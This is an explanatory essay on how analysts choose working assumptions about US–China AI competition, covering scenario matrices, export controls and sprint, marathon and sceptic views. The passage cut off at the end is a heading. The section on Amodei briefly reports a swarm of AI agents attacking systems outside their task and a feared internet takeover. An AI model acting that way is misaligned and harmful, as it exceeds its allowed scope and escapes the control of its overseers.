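# How analysts choose working assumptions about AI competition when its structure is uncertain

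## Why AI strategy needs working assumptions

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military power. They must decide how much to spend on research, which chips companies may sell abroad, how closely to guard the most capable models, and how hard to promote the everyday use of AI. Which choices are wise depends on what kind of competition this is, and nobody knows that yet. Analysts therefore reason from working assumptions, propositions they use to guide analysis and decisions without claiming to have proved them.

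People often base their views on AI strategy on assumptions they don't state. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, made this point in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They observed that people who want to put frontier research first assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard to replicate, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* also attributed disputes over AI regulation to differing assumptions, arguing that opponents of regulation mostly expect AI to matter less than supporters of regulation do, so the two sides have different technologies in mind.

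### The terms of competition

Four questions decide what winning would require. Together their answers make up the terms of competition.

The word "race" implies a finish line, a winner, a loser and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner, as Sam Roggeveen noted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. The usual candidates for the finish line are artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds people in nearly all of them. In July 2025, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* compared the contest with the atomic bomb and the moon landing, goals anyone could recognise once they were reached, and found no comparably clear goal for AI.

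*Does a lead last?* A decisive lead is an advantage so large or self-reinforcing that rivals cannot recover. It might come from an AI system that improves its own successors, or from a cyber capability that disables an opponent's command systems. People often cite the first atomic bomb as a precedent, but it can support either answer. Roggeveen thinks the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but is less sure that coming second or third mattered as much in the Cold War.

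*How easily can rivals copy?* A follower can steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) or train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one (distillation). But if the frontier depends on scarce chips, large data centres and experienced staff, having the model only partly closes the gap. Sullivan and Feldman treat a permanent lead as the extreme case of difficult copying. It is useful to separate the difficulty of copying from the permanence of a lead, because a rival can end a lead by making the same discovery independently, and a leader can stay ahead despite easy copying by improving faster than followers imitate.

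China may be trying to reach the frontier first, or it may be concentrating on diffusion, the spread of AI into use across an economy, a military or other countries, while planning to imitate American breakthroughs as they appear. Treating China as a single actor is also an assumption. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* described Chinese firms with quite different commercial motives. For example, Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to bring customers to its cloud business, and DeepSeek released its own to attract research talent.

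More evidence would help with all of these questions, but it will not settle them in time. Adam Segal reported in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect scaling laws to hold, meaning that performance will keep rising predictably with model size, data and computing power, and that superintelligence could then follow within three to five years. But the evidence for those laws comes from systems already built, and whether the pattern continues as far as superintelligence is in dispute. Analysts also cannot observe how long a lead will last before they have to make a decision. Past delays between American models and Chinese imitations show how fast firms copied earlier methods, but the next important method may be harder to copy. A rival's officials can also conceal their intentions or change them. Sullivan and Feldman, for example, expect that China would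 start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence.

American policy changes the conditions it is supposed to respond to. Tighter chip controls make it harder for China to catch up, and a visible American sprint may persuade Chinese leaders to begin their own. If China then falls behind or speeds up, observers see only what happened under the policy Washington chose, not what would have happened under a different one.

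Governments have to make decisions about AI even when the structure of competition is uncertain. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a 132-page rule restricting sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department skipped the usual notice and comment process and gave companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to obtain new licences. Waiting for better evidence would also have had lasting effects, since chips are hard to get back once they reach a foreign data centre.

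### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can put a number on the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk. It does not know which houses will burn, but it can estimate roughly how many from long records. When the probabilities are agreed, an analyst can in principle choose a policy by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products for each policy, and taking the policy with the highest total.

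*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes for the research organisation RAND, gave deep uncertainty its now-standard definition. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that relates actions to consequences, the probabilities to place on its inputs, or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these problems is enough to undermine an expected-value calculation.

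In AI competition, people disagree about the model, the probabilities and the values. On the model, Second Thoughts contrasted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote that the world was on course for AGI by 2027, with the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expected progress towards AGI to take decades. On the probabilities, it cited two guesses from 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. These guesses are difficult even to average because they are estimates of different quantities. On values, some people think the world is safe only if one power controls the strongest AI,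 while others think that is the outcome to prevent.

Anyone can assign a personal probability to anything, and that may be enough for someone deciding alone. It does little for a committee in which one member puts the chance of superintelligence this decade at 5% and another at 70%, with no record of similar cases to bring their estimates closer. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, pointed out that much of the psychology of judgement rests on tasks with known probabilities, such as drawing balls from urns, and that critics doubt whether real-world uncertainties reduce to such tasks.

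### What an axiom does

The claim that Chinese laboratories are racing for AGI can serve as any of four kinds of statement that are easy to confuse.

Analysts can use the claim that AI competitors are racing in four ways. As a *forecast*, it comes with a probability and a date, and events can prove the forecaster right or wrong. As a *working assumption*, it is something an analyst supposes in order to work out what follows for one budget, and may drop the next day. A *planning scenario* is a fuller description of a possible future, in which the competitors race and, say, one steals an American model. Planners test policies against the scenario and need not think it likely. The claim becomes a *strategic axiom* when analysts agree to reason from it in one decision after another, without claiming that it is proved.

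In "The Nature of Foreign Policy: The Calculated versus the Axiomatic" (*Daedalus*, 1962), the historian Ernest May showed how much officials rely on working assumptions. Officials make calculated policy by weighing the gains and losses of the case in front of them, and axiomatic policy by applying a principle they already hold, often one drawn from an earlier crisis.

The Korean War is the standard illustration. In January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. When North Korea invaded in June, President Truman sent American forces within days. Gurtov (2010) applied May's distinction to that reversal in *From Korea to Vietnam*. Truman's first thoughts on hearing the news were of Munich, Manchuria and Ethiopia, where the democracies had failed to stop an aggressor in the 1930s. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary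 of state, said the American response would have been the same wherever the invasion had happened. Gurtov does not call the decision purely axiomatic, since officials did weigh the security of Japan and Taiwan. But the inner circle had already accepted "no appeasement" as a principle, so nobody in it questioned whether to intervene, and they only had to work out how.

The same principles then led the United States into Vietnam. By March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, attributed 70% of the American purpose there to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20% to keeping territory out of Chinese hands and 10% to giving the South Vietnamese a better life. Presidents had come to doubt that they could win, but Gurtov argues that officials carried on without seriously asking whether the loss of one country would bring down its neighbours. He concedes that the officials can reasonably be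 defended, because they had watched the Soviet Union clamp down on Eastern Europe and had grounds to expect more such behaviour.

An axiom saves time and keeps separate decisions consistent, but if it is false, it makes them all wrong in the same direction. The people who held the Cold War axioms were convinced of them and seldom thought of them as assumptions. A strategic axiom here means one that analysts state openly and could withdraw. Actual debate about AI falls somewhere between conviction and open assumption. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* described how, after the release of ChatGPT, American policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever got there first would dominate, and built a strategy towards China on them.

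### Three views

Those ideas make up the *sprint view*, the assumption that the competition is a short race to AGI whose winner gains a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner put it starkly: "If we can get three months ahead, we win." In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a critic, summarised the accompanying policy as accelerating as much as possible at home and denying China as much access to chips and technology as possible.

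On the *marathon view*, advantage comes from spreading AI through the economy over the long run, and leads in models erode. The technology writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, prefers to speak of winning "the AI future" rather than the AI race, and wants the United States to build more power supply and manufacturing and to get companies using AI. In *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby likewise suggested that the outcome may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

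The *sceptic view* holds that AI's strategic effects will be limited or slow, so the main danger is overinvestment. Cowen's growth estimate fits this view, as does the conclusion in Axios that the race is "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". A sceptic can accept that models will keep improving quickly and still doubt that this will do much to change the balance of power between states.

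How impressed someone is by AI does not determine which of these views they hold. Wang says he is no sceptic of AI. He doubts only that anyone will gain a decisive lead, because he expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* noted that a strategy of breakaway dominance works only if there is a breakthrough that its owner can defend. Someone could therefore expect superintelligence within a few years and still reject the sprint view.

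### One policy under different answers

Export controls on AI chips show how much depends on the answers. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China because developers use them to train and run large models. But in 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia, the leading supplier, sell China a version of its Hopper chip, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them, and the Commerce Department had issued its new rule. Officials meant the rule to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, which its text calls "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". The term suggests one answer about the finish line, though it may be only a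 label.

A rough formula helps distinguish the four answers. Let *d* be the number of months by which controls delay Chinese developers, *v* the value to the United States of each extra month of lead, and *c* the combined harm from lost sales, friction with other buyers and encouragement to China's own chip industry. The controls are worth having if *d* × *v* exceeds *c*.

*v* depends partly on whether there is a finish line. If superintelligence is attainable and the two countries are close, one month could decide who gets there first, and *v* is enormous. If one side is three years ahead, an extra month would change little, so *v* also depends on the gap. Sullivan and Feldman recommend that Washington tighten controls as far as it can enforce them if superintelligence is attainable, copying is difficult and China is racing. If progress levels off instead, a month of lead is worth a month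 of somewhat better products and weapons. Controls can still slow China down, but the United States then also needs foreign customers for its systems, and they warn against controls that hinder deployment abroad.

Whether a lead lasts also affects *v*. Suppose controls give the United States a twelve-month lead. If its systems speed up the invention of their successors, the gap will be wider than twelve months by the end of the year and still growing. If leads erode, the United States gets one year with better systems than its rival. It could use that year to repair its cyber defences, which would have some value, but it would not end the year dominant.

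Ease of copying mainly affects *d*, and the effect depends on why copying is easy. Controls currently target computing power, the input where the American advantage is greatest. Colin Kahl, writing in Foreign Affairs, put the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and China's at around 10%. If frontier work depends on having that hardware, *d* is large. If Chinese developers catch up through distillation, theft or the spread of better algorithms, Sullivan and Feldman judge that controls still give the US some time. If China makes adequate chips of its own, they consider controls essentially useless.

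China's behaviour affects the case for chip controls in two ways. If China is racing, it wants chips for huge training runs, which controls obstruct. If it is concentrating on diffusion, it needs fewer chips for training but still needs them to run models for its users, so controls do less to protect the American lead at the frontier and more to slow Chinese adoption. In that case, controls could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States is sprinting and that they must do the same, which would add to *c*. But a stock of advanced chips would let China start racing quickly if it changed its mind, so some controls may be worth keeping as insurance even if it is not racing now.

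Because *d* multiplies *v*, the answers have to be considered together. If Chinese chips are good enough to make *d* zero, the value of a month of lead doesn't matter, and someone who holds the sprint view has no more reason to support controls than a sceptic does.

A government that must decide on such a policy before the answers are known has four options. It can back the future it thinks most likely and hedge against the others, as Sullivan and Feldman propose with a matrix of eight possible worlds. It can plan for the worst future, however unlikely. It can look for policies that need no working assumption because they do tolerably well under every answer, which is the aim of robust decision making. Or it can bring together the experts who disagree to negotiate premises they are all willing to reason from.

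## Picking the most likely future and hedging it

Officials who spend a billion dollars on data centres rather than ships are betting on how much AI will matter, even if they don't say so. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) argue in *A Better Crystal Ball* that every policy is a prediction, and that a country that prepared for every threat it could imagine would have little money left for anything else.

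It therefore makes sense to plan for the most likely future and hedge against the others. Planners first fund what the country will most probably need, then spend smaller sums to limit the damage if another future arrives. A list of possible futures without probabilities is much less useful for setting budgets. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". A range that wide is hard to turn into a strategy, and they concluded that decision-makers also need to know which future is most likely. Henry Kissinger, who according to Lawfare described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future", had asked for estimates of the odds in 1973.

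A best guess that officials have written down is also easier to correct than an unspoken assumption, because their colleagues can point to events that contradict it.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In their *Foreign Affairs* article of January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman turned this approach into a procedure for AI. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence? The alternative is what they call bounded and jagged intelligence: systems that run into limits, at least for a while, and that may excel at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgement or some physical tasks.
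- Is it hard to catch up after a rival's breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier? Even if it is concentrating on diffusion, it may build an occasional large model to signal progress and keep the United States focused on the frontier.

Three questions with two answers each give eight possible worlds, and each world calls for a different American policy.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main aim of US policy |
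|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead, at a pace safety work can match |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and build resilience |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and get systems into early use |
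| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Entrench a comfortable lead and share it selectively |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default infrastructure |

World One resembles an arms race. Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, secrecy and wider use of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. It would have to choose between merging frontier development into one secure organisation and keeping several laboratories in competition, in the hope that parallel experiments bring faster progress. It would also need to talk to China, because both countries would fear losing control of the systems they were building. Sullivan and Feldman think an agreement to limit development is plausible but fragile, since each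 side would be tempted to break it and would struggle to verify that the other was complying. If the United States won the race, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following.

World Three differs from World One only in that catching up is easy, but this changes most of the policy. A single national project would add little security, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Private laboratories would have trouble raising money once investors saw copying eliminate their profits. The government would put much more effort into cyber defence, biosecurity and protecting infrastructure, because it would assume that hostile states and perhaps terrorists will obtain powerful systems. It would still pay for frontier research, since falling even briefly behind a rival could be dangerous. Cooperation with China is somewhat easier to imagine here than in World One, as neither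 government wants the technology to reach rogue states.

In World Eight, AI looks like many earlier technologies. American firms innovate, others copy them, open-source models probably dominate, and investment follows the revenue companies expect. Sullivan and Feldman compare this contest to the one over 5G mobile networks, where deployment and scale mattered most. The government would need to get trusted American and allied systems installed around the world before cheap Chinese ones.

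After filling in the matrix, policymakers choose a base case, the world they consider most likely, and check whether each major proposal makes sense in it. They then look for ways to limit the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if they think those worlds unlikely. Next they sort policies into those that work in several worlds, those that are easy to reverse, and those that would do damage if the base case proved false. The government should have a plan ready for all eight worlds. The National Security Council would test policy against the matrix, and the intelligence agencies would watch for developments on the three questions and revise the odds.

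A planner whose base case is World Eight might be asked to merge the leading American laboratories into one national project. The proposal fails the first test, because there is little reason to centralise a technology that everyone will copy. It would suit World One, but it is hard to reverse, since competing teams cannot easily be reassembled once they are broken up. The planner might reject the merger and still pay lawyers to draft the emergency powers and engineers to design secure sites, which would cost little and save time if World One came about.

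Sullivan and Feldman do not name a base case, but Sullivan's statements elsewhere amount to a base case and a hedge. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), the interviewer, Walter Isaacson, suggested that World One might be the most likely. Sullivan replied that many people, including the heads of major American laboratories, would say they were living in it, but he did not say so himself, and he also called easy catch-up "totally credible". He came closer to choosing a few months later in *The Tech High Ground* (2026), where he wrote that the technology contest with China "has no end date" and that the image of a finish line was misleading. That view assumes a marathon. He had already described his approach to the other possibility in 2025, when he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he did not consider powerful AI inevitable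 by 2030 but built "a planning assumption that this is distinctly possible".

### How likely is the base case?

Suppose a planner thinks superintelligence is attainable, catching up is hard and China is racing, gives each answer a 60% chance, and treats the three as independent. The probability of World One is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. It is still the most likely of the eight worlds, because the next most likely, which each differ from it by one answer, have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 14%. But there is a 78% chance the planner has at least one answer wrong. The chance of exactly one mistake is 43%, of two 29% and of three 6%. For World One to be more likely than not, the planner would have to be about 80% sure of each answer.

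Every extra event a story requires makes it less probable, as Scoblic and Tetlock pointed out. People tend to overlook this because detail often makes a story more believable.

Few policies depend on all three answers, so the arithmetic weakens the case for some less than for others. A new Manhattan Project does depend on all three. Sullivan and Feldman think one is probably unnecessary if China is not racing, and they see little security value in a single national champion if rivals can copy it. On the planner's figures, such a project therefore suits a world with a probability of only 22%. The value of protecting model weights from theft depends mainly on whether catching up is otherwise hard, so the planner can be 60% confident that protection will be worthwhile. Checking how many answers a policy depends on usefully supplements the test against the base case. A policy that suits only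 an unlikely world may still be worth adopting if the stakes there are high enough, which is a question for formal decision rules.

The three answers are probably not independent. Sullivan and Feldman say that Beijing's choice will depend partly on how it judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. Suppose the chance of China racing is 90% if superintelligence is attainable and 15% if it is not. The overall chance of racing is still 60% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15), but the probability of World One is now about 32% (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6). World Two, in which the United States builds superintelligence while China holds back, falls from 14% to less than 4%. World Six, with bounded AI, difficult copying and no Chinese race, rises from 10% to 20%.

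If the three answers were always either all right or all wrong, the base case would have a probability of 60%. Correlation can also lower its probability. If China races, it builds laboratories and data centres that make catching up easier. Suppose the chance that catching up is hard is 50% when China races and 75% when it does not, and the pace of progress is independent of both. The probability of World One then falls to 18%.

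Correlation also changes how quickly a base case can become out of date. If the answers are independent, learning that superintelligence is attainable would raise the probability of World One from 22% to 36%. If progress and Chinese racing are linked, it would raise the probability from 32% to 54%, because the same news is also evidence about whether China is racing. A planner who revises each answer separately will react too slowly.

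### Webster's case for the marathon view

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (August 2025), Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, recommended that the United States adopt the marathon view "for now" as its base case. He chose it by asking what each camp would have the country do and what would happen if that camp were wrong.

Sprinters would put nearly everything into reaching AGI before China. The government would help companies build huge data centres for training models, find electricity for them by any available means, hoard advanced chips and hold back Chinese AGI development. It would guard key people and sites, including the facility at Spruce Pine that produces ultra-pure quartz for semiconductors. It would have to put other defence programmes second, and Webster suggests that it might cut back or even cancel its next fighter aircraft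 or attack submarine.

Marathoners care more about inference, or running finished models for users, than about training new ones. They would build smaller data centres closer to users, control costs and encourage adoption one industry at a time. For electricity they would rely on solar power, batteries and natural gas in the short term, and on advanced reactors later. They would also cultivate a wide group of partners. Webster thinks India could in some respects be the most valuable partner, because of the number of skilled people it could supply.

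Sceptics would treat AI as "guilty until proven useful" and spend the money on ships and long-range weapons instead. They also have doubts about allied chip controls, because they would be happy to see China overinvest in AI.

The consequences of being wrong differ considerably between the strategies. If the United States sprints and AGI does not arrive, it loses hundreds of billions of dollars while China consolidates its lead in manufacturing. If it follows the sceptics and they are wrong, it must accept Chinese dominance or try to catch up at a higher cost than either of the other camps would have incurred. Webster sees few hedges for a sceptic beyond watching what happens. A country that follows the marathon strategy can scale its efforts up or down as evidence comes in. It can insure against an AI bust by investing in other technologies, such as quantum computing, and against a breakthrough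 by preparing for a sprint, for example by laying the groundwork for a very large government-scale data centre campus.

This is a good argument for keeping options open, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that AGI was unlikely in the near term, a judgement that rapid progress since August 2025 has weakened. The other is that three camps cover the important possibilities. Each camp is a set of answers, and none matches World Three, where superintelligence arrives and rivals copy it. Three sets might be enough if the answers were strongly correlated, but otherwise a planner needs something closer to the full matrix.

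### Middle cases and missing axes

Two-by-two grids are the standard tool of scenario planning, but critics find them too simple. In *N-Factorial Scenarios*, Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) argued that most of them rest on false distinctions, pairs of options that overlap or leave something out. Unlike "superintelligence or no superintelligence", the pair "superintelligence or bounded and jagged intelligence" doesn't cover every case, because AI might improve steadily for decades without reaching a limit or entering runaway growth. The two options can also overlap. A system might be far better than people at AI research and cyber operations but poor at physical work, and this jagged system could still give its owner much of the advantage that Sullivan and Feldman associate with superintelligence.

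The answer to the question about China may be a middle case. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) examined Chinese policy through four interpretations and judged that the country's approach to AGI was best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

Sullivan and Feldman anticipated this objection. They accept that each axis could be a spectrum, but expect China's behaviour as a whole to come close to either racing or not racing. For intermediate cases they recommend thinking in probabilities, treating a partial Chinese effort as a higher chance that China follows closely or unexpectedly closes the gap. That helps, but an even chance of a full race is different from the certainty of a half-hearted one. A government facing the first wants a hedge that takes effect if the race begins, while a government facing the second wants a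 permanent budget for staying ahead of a well-funded follower. Adding a middle value to each axis would separate the two cases, but would mean analysing 27 worlds instead of eight.

Choosing the questions also means adopting starting assumptions. With their three questions, Sullivan and Feldman assume that the contest between the United States and China should organise American strategy. RAND also described eight scenarios for the geopolitical results of AGI, but based them on how centralised its development and ownership are. In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, Washington decides the number of frontier laboratories after working out which world it is in. A planner who starts from RAND's question will therefore notice different dangers.

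Roth and colleagues quote George Wright and George Cairns, who advise scenario planners that if a combination in the grid is implausible, its two factors are not independent and should be merged to make room for another. World Two comes close to failing this test, because Sullivan and Feldman themselves doubt that China would hold back for long once the United States had superintelligence. Merging progress with Chinese strategy, as the rule suggests, would make room for a factor covering whether people can keep control of the most capable systems. Sullivan and Feldman do propose an axis of beneficial and dangerous superintelligence, but only once superintelligence is clearly within reach. Until then, they treat loss of control as a risk to manage within several of the worlds. They generally answer complaints about the axes by saying that the matrix is meant to bring assumptions into the open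 and that policymakers should redraw it as circumstances change.

### Updating in time

The approach depends on revising the odds, but the article gives little guidance on how to do so. Scoblic and Tetlock reported that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so asking them directly whether superintelligence is attainable may not help much. They recommended breaking each scenario into clusters of short-term questions, each precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, developed a similar procedure. Analysts divide a scenario into its driving forces, look for observable signals of each, and turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions. They then update the scenarios as the forecasts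 change.

For the question about catching up, analysts might forecast whether any Chinese laboratory will match a named American model on a named test within six months of its release. For the question about racing, suppose they start with a 60% chance that China is racing, or odds of 3 to 2, and choose a signal that is twice as likely to appear if it is racing as if it is not. If the signal appears, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. People who have pictured a base case in detail become quicker to see evidence for it, and precise questions also protect against this.

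A flexible strategy works only if its users can notice a change and complete their response before it is too late to help. Webster said that AI has "recognition and observability lags", and noted that running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 had become 280 times cheaper in about two years. He meant this as a warning to sceptics, but it also applies to anyone who plans for a marathon and intends to sprint if the evidence changes.

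Some participants in the debate believe the period is already short. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that the United States and its allies have "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objected that in January 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asked why the date had moved to 2028. The change is a reason to distrust precise deadlines, but it is weaker evidence against a short period, since the period could still be short if it starts later.

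Webster's answer is to prepare for a sprint before deciding to run one. Suppose officials need six months to recognise a breakthrough and 18 months to build a campus, and the window lasts 12 months. If they wait for the breakthrough before preparing, they will finish the campus a year too late. If they have already secured a site, permits and a power supply, construction might take nine months, but the total of 15 months would still be too long. They would also have to agree in advance which signals to act on, so that they could recognise a breakthrough within three months. For a six-month window, they would need the campus largely built and the chips already bought, and the hedge would then cost nearly as much as the sprint.

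## Planning for the most dangerous future

Other analysts plan for the most dangerous future instead of the most likely one. Some of them want officials to be ready for it without predicting that it will happen. Others want officials to treat a decisive race as already under way and to judge policies by whether they help to win it.

### Preparing without predicting

Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND argued for readiness in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), recalling how events had overturned the plans of three presidents. The attacks of September 2001 ended George W. Bush's attempt to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruined Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind these crises,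 but generally failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take.

Chorev and Predd expect AI to be more disruptive still, though they accept that nobody can be certain how it will develop. Someone who doubts that AGI is near can take their advice, because they ask officials only to be ready to change their plans and to take practical steps now to reduce the risks. RAND later proposed a similar but broader strategy called Freedom of Action. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the United States would spend money now to keep its options open under this strategy, including on tools to verify international agreements and on "break-glass" plans for crises.

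The two positions lead to very different budgets. Officials who fear that a Chinese laboratory will reach superintelligence first might write an emergency plan for taking over private computing power and rehearse it once a year, at a cost of a few million dollars. If they instead treated the race as already under way, they would start paying for the full sprint that Webster described. A sceptic who wants more ships could accept the rehearsals but not the sprint.

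### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued for taking a decisive race as the working assumption. He wrote that superintelligence would give a military billions of automated scientists and engineers, who might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Coalition forces with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He also thought the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used.

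He then argued that China could compete, although its best models at the time only matched those of second-tier American laboratories. He thought that its 7-nanometre chips were good enough, that it could build power stations much faster than the United States, and that weak security at American laboratories would let it steal algorithms or finished models. He admitted that he did not know what Chinese leaders intended and that they might mismanage the effort. He still wanted the United States to adopt a strategic axiom and "operate under the assumption" that China would make an all-out attempt at AGI.

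He most feared a permanent dictatorship. Earlier dictators had to worry about coups and revolts, but one with obedient robotic soldiers and police might never lose power. A large lead would also help with safety. With a two-year lead, American developers could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they could control their systems, which a two-month lead would not allow. He considered a treaty fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to break it and race ahead.

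### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic reached a similar position but put more weight on chips. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference that chips might be the only advantage the United States still had over China. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate that December, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor Washington could control. Aschenbrenner had expected China to make enough chips within a few years, and thought electricity and construction would limit the largest projects.

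Anthropic developed the argument in its *2028* paper of May 2026. It expects transformative AI, which it describes as "a country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028. It argues that the countries with the most computing power will build the most capable systems and shape the rules for using them. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic expects an early advantage to grow, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their models increasingly help to build the next ones. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed within several months of American ones only by smuggling chips, renting restricted chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

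In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington has closed these routes. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and China does not match that year's new capabilities until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their computer networks and agree on rules for AI, and Beijing has more reason to negotiate. In the second scenario, the controls still have gaps or Washington loosens them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres also win customers in poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

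To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic wants tighter enforcement against smuggling, controls on remote access to chips and stricter limits on chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to punish distillation, help American laboratories share information about it, and promote American AI abroad. The company holds only part of the sprint view. Its working assumption is that a short period will shape a long contest, which it says has no finish line. It counts adoption at home and sales abroad as separate fronts, though it ranks model capability above both.

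The lead of 12 to 24 months is the least well supported part of the argument. Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible". It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but does not show how that advantage would produce a lead of that length.

### Using a lead to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei wanted American developers to use some of their lead to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees,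 that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. He thought an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quoted Amodei's condition that any slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American developers are six months ahead, they can slow down by six months at most. That is much less than the year or two Amodei wants, and Anthropic had put the actual lead at "at least several months". A lead of 12 to 24 months would be just enough, and using all of it would leave the United States and China level. His plan therefore depends on chip controls to lengthen the lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei had asked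 Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

Amodei's rule also depends on how dangerous Chinese projects would be. He wrote that they would run risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if the projects avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. Shultz replied that he had no evidence that Chinese developers were unconcerned about losing control of AI, and disputed that American companies were preventing such a loss. Anthropic's May paper offered some evidence on Chinese safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common form of attack, against 8% for American models. But the compliance rates measure vulnerability to misuse by people, which is a different problem from AI systems escaping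 control.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University remarked, as Stan reported, that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This commercial interest is a reason to check the premises, though it does not make them false.

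### Why plan against an unlikely disaster?

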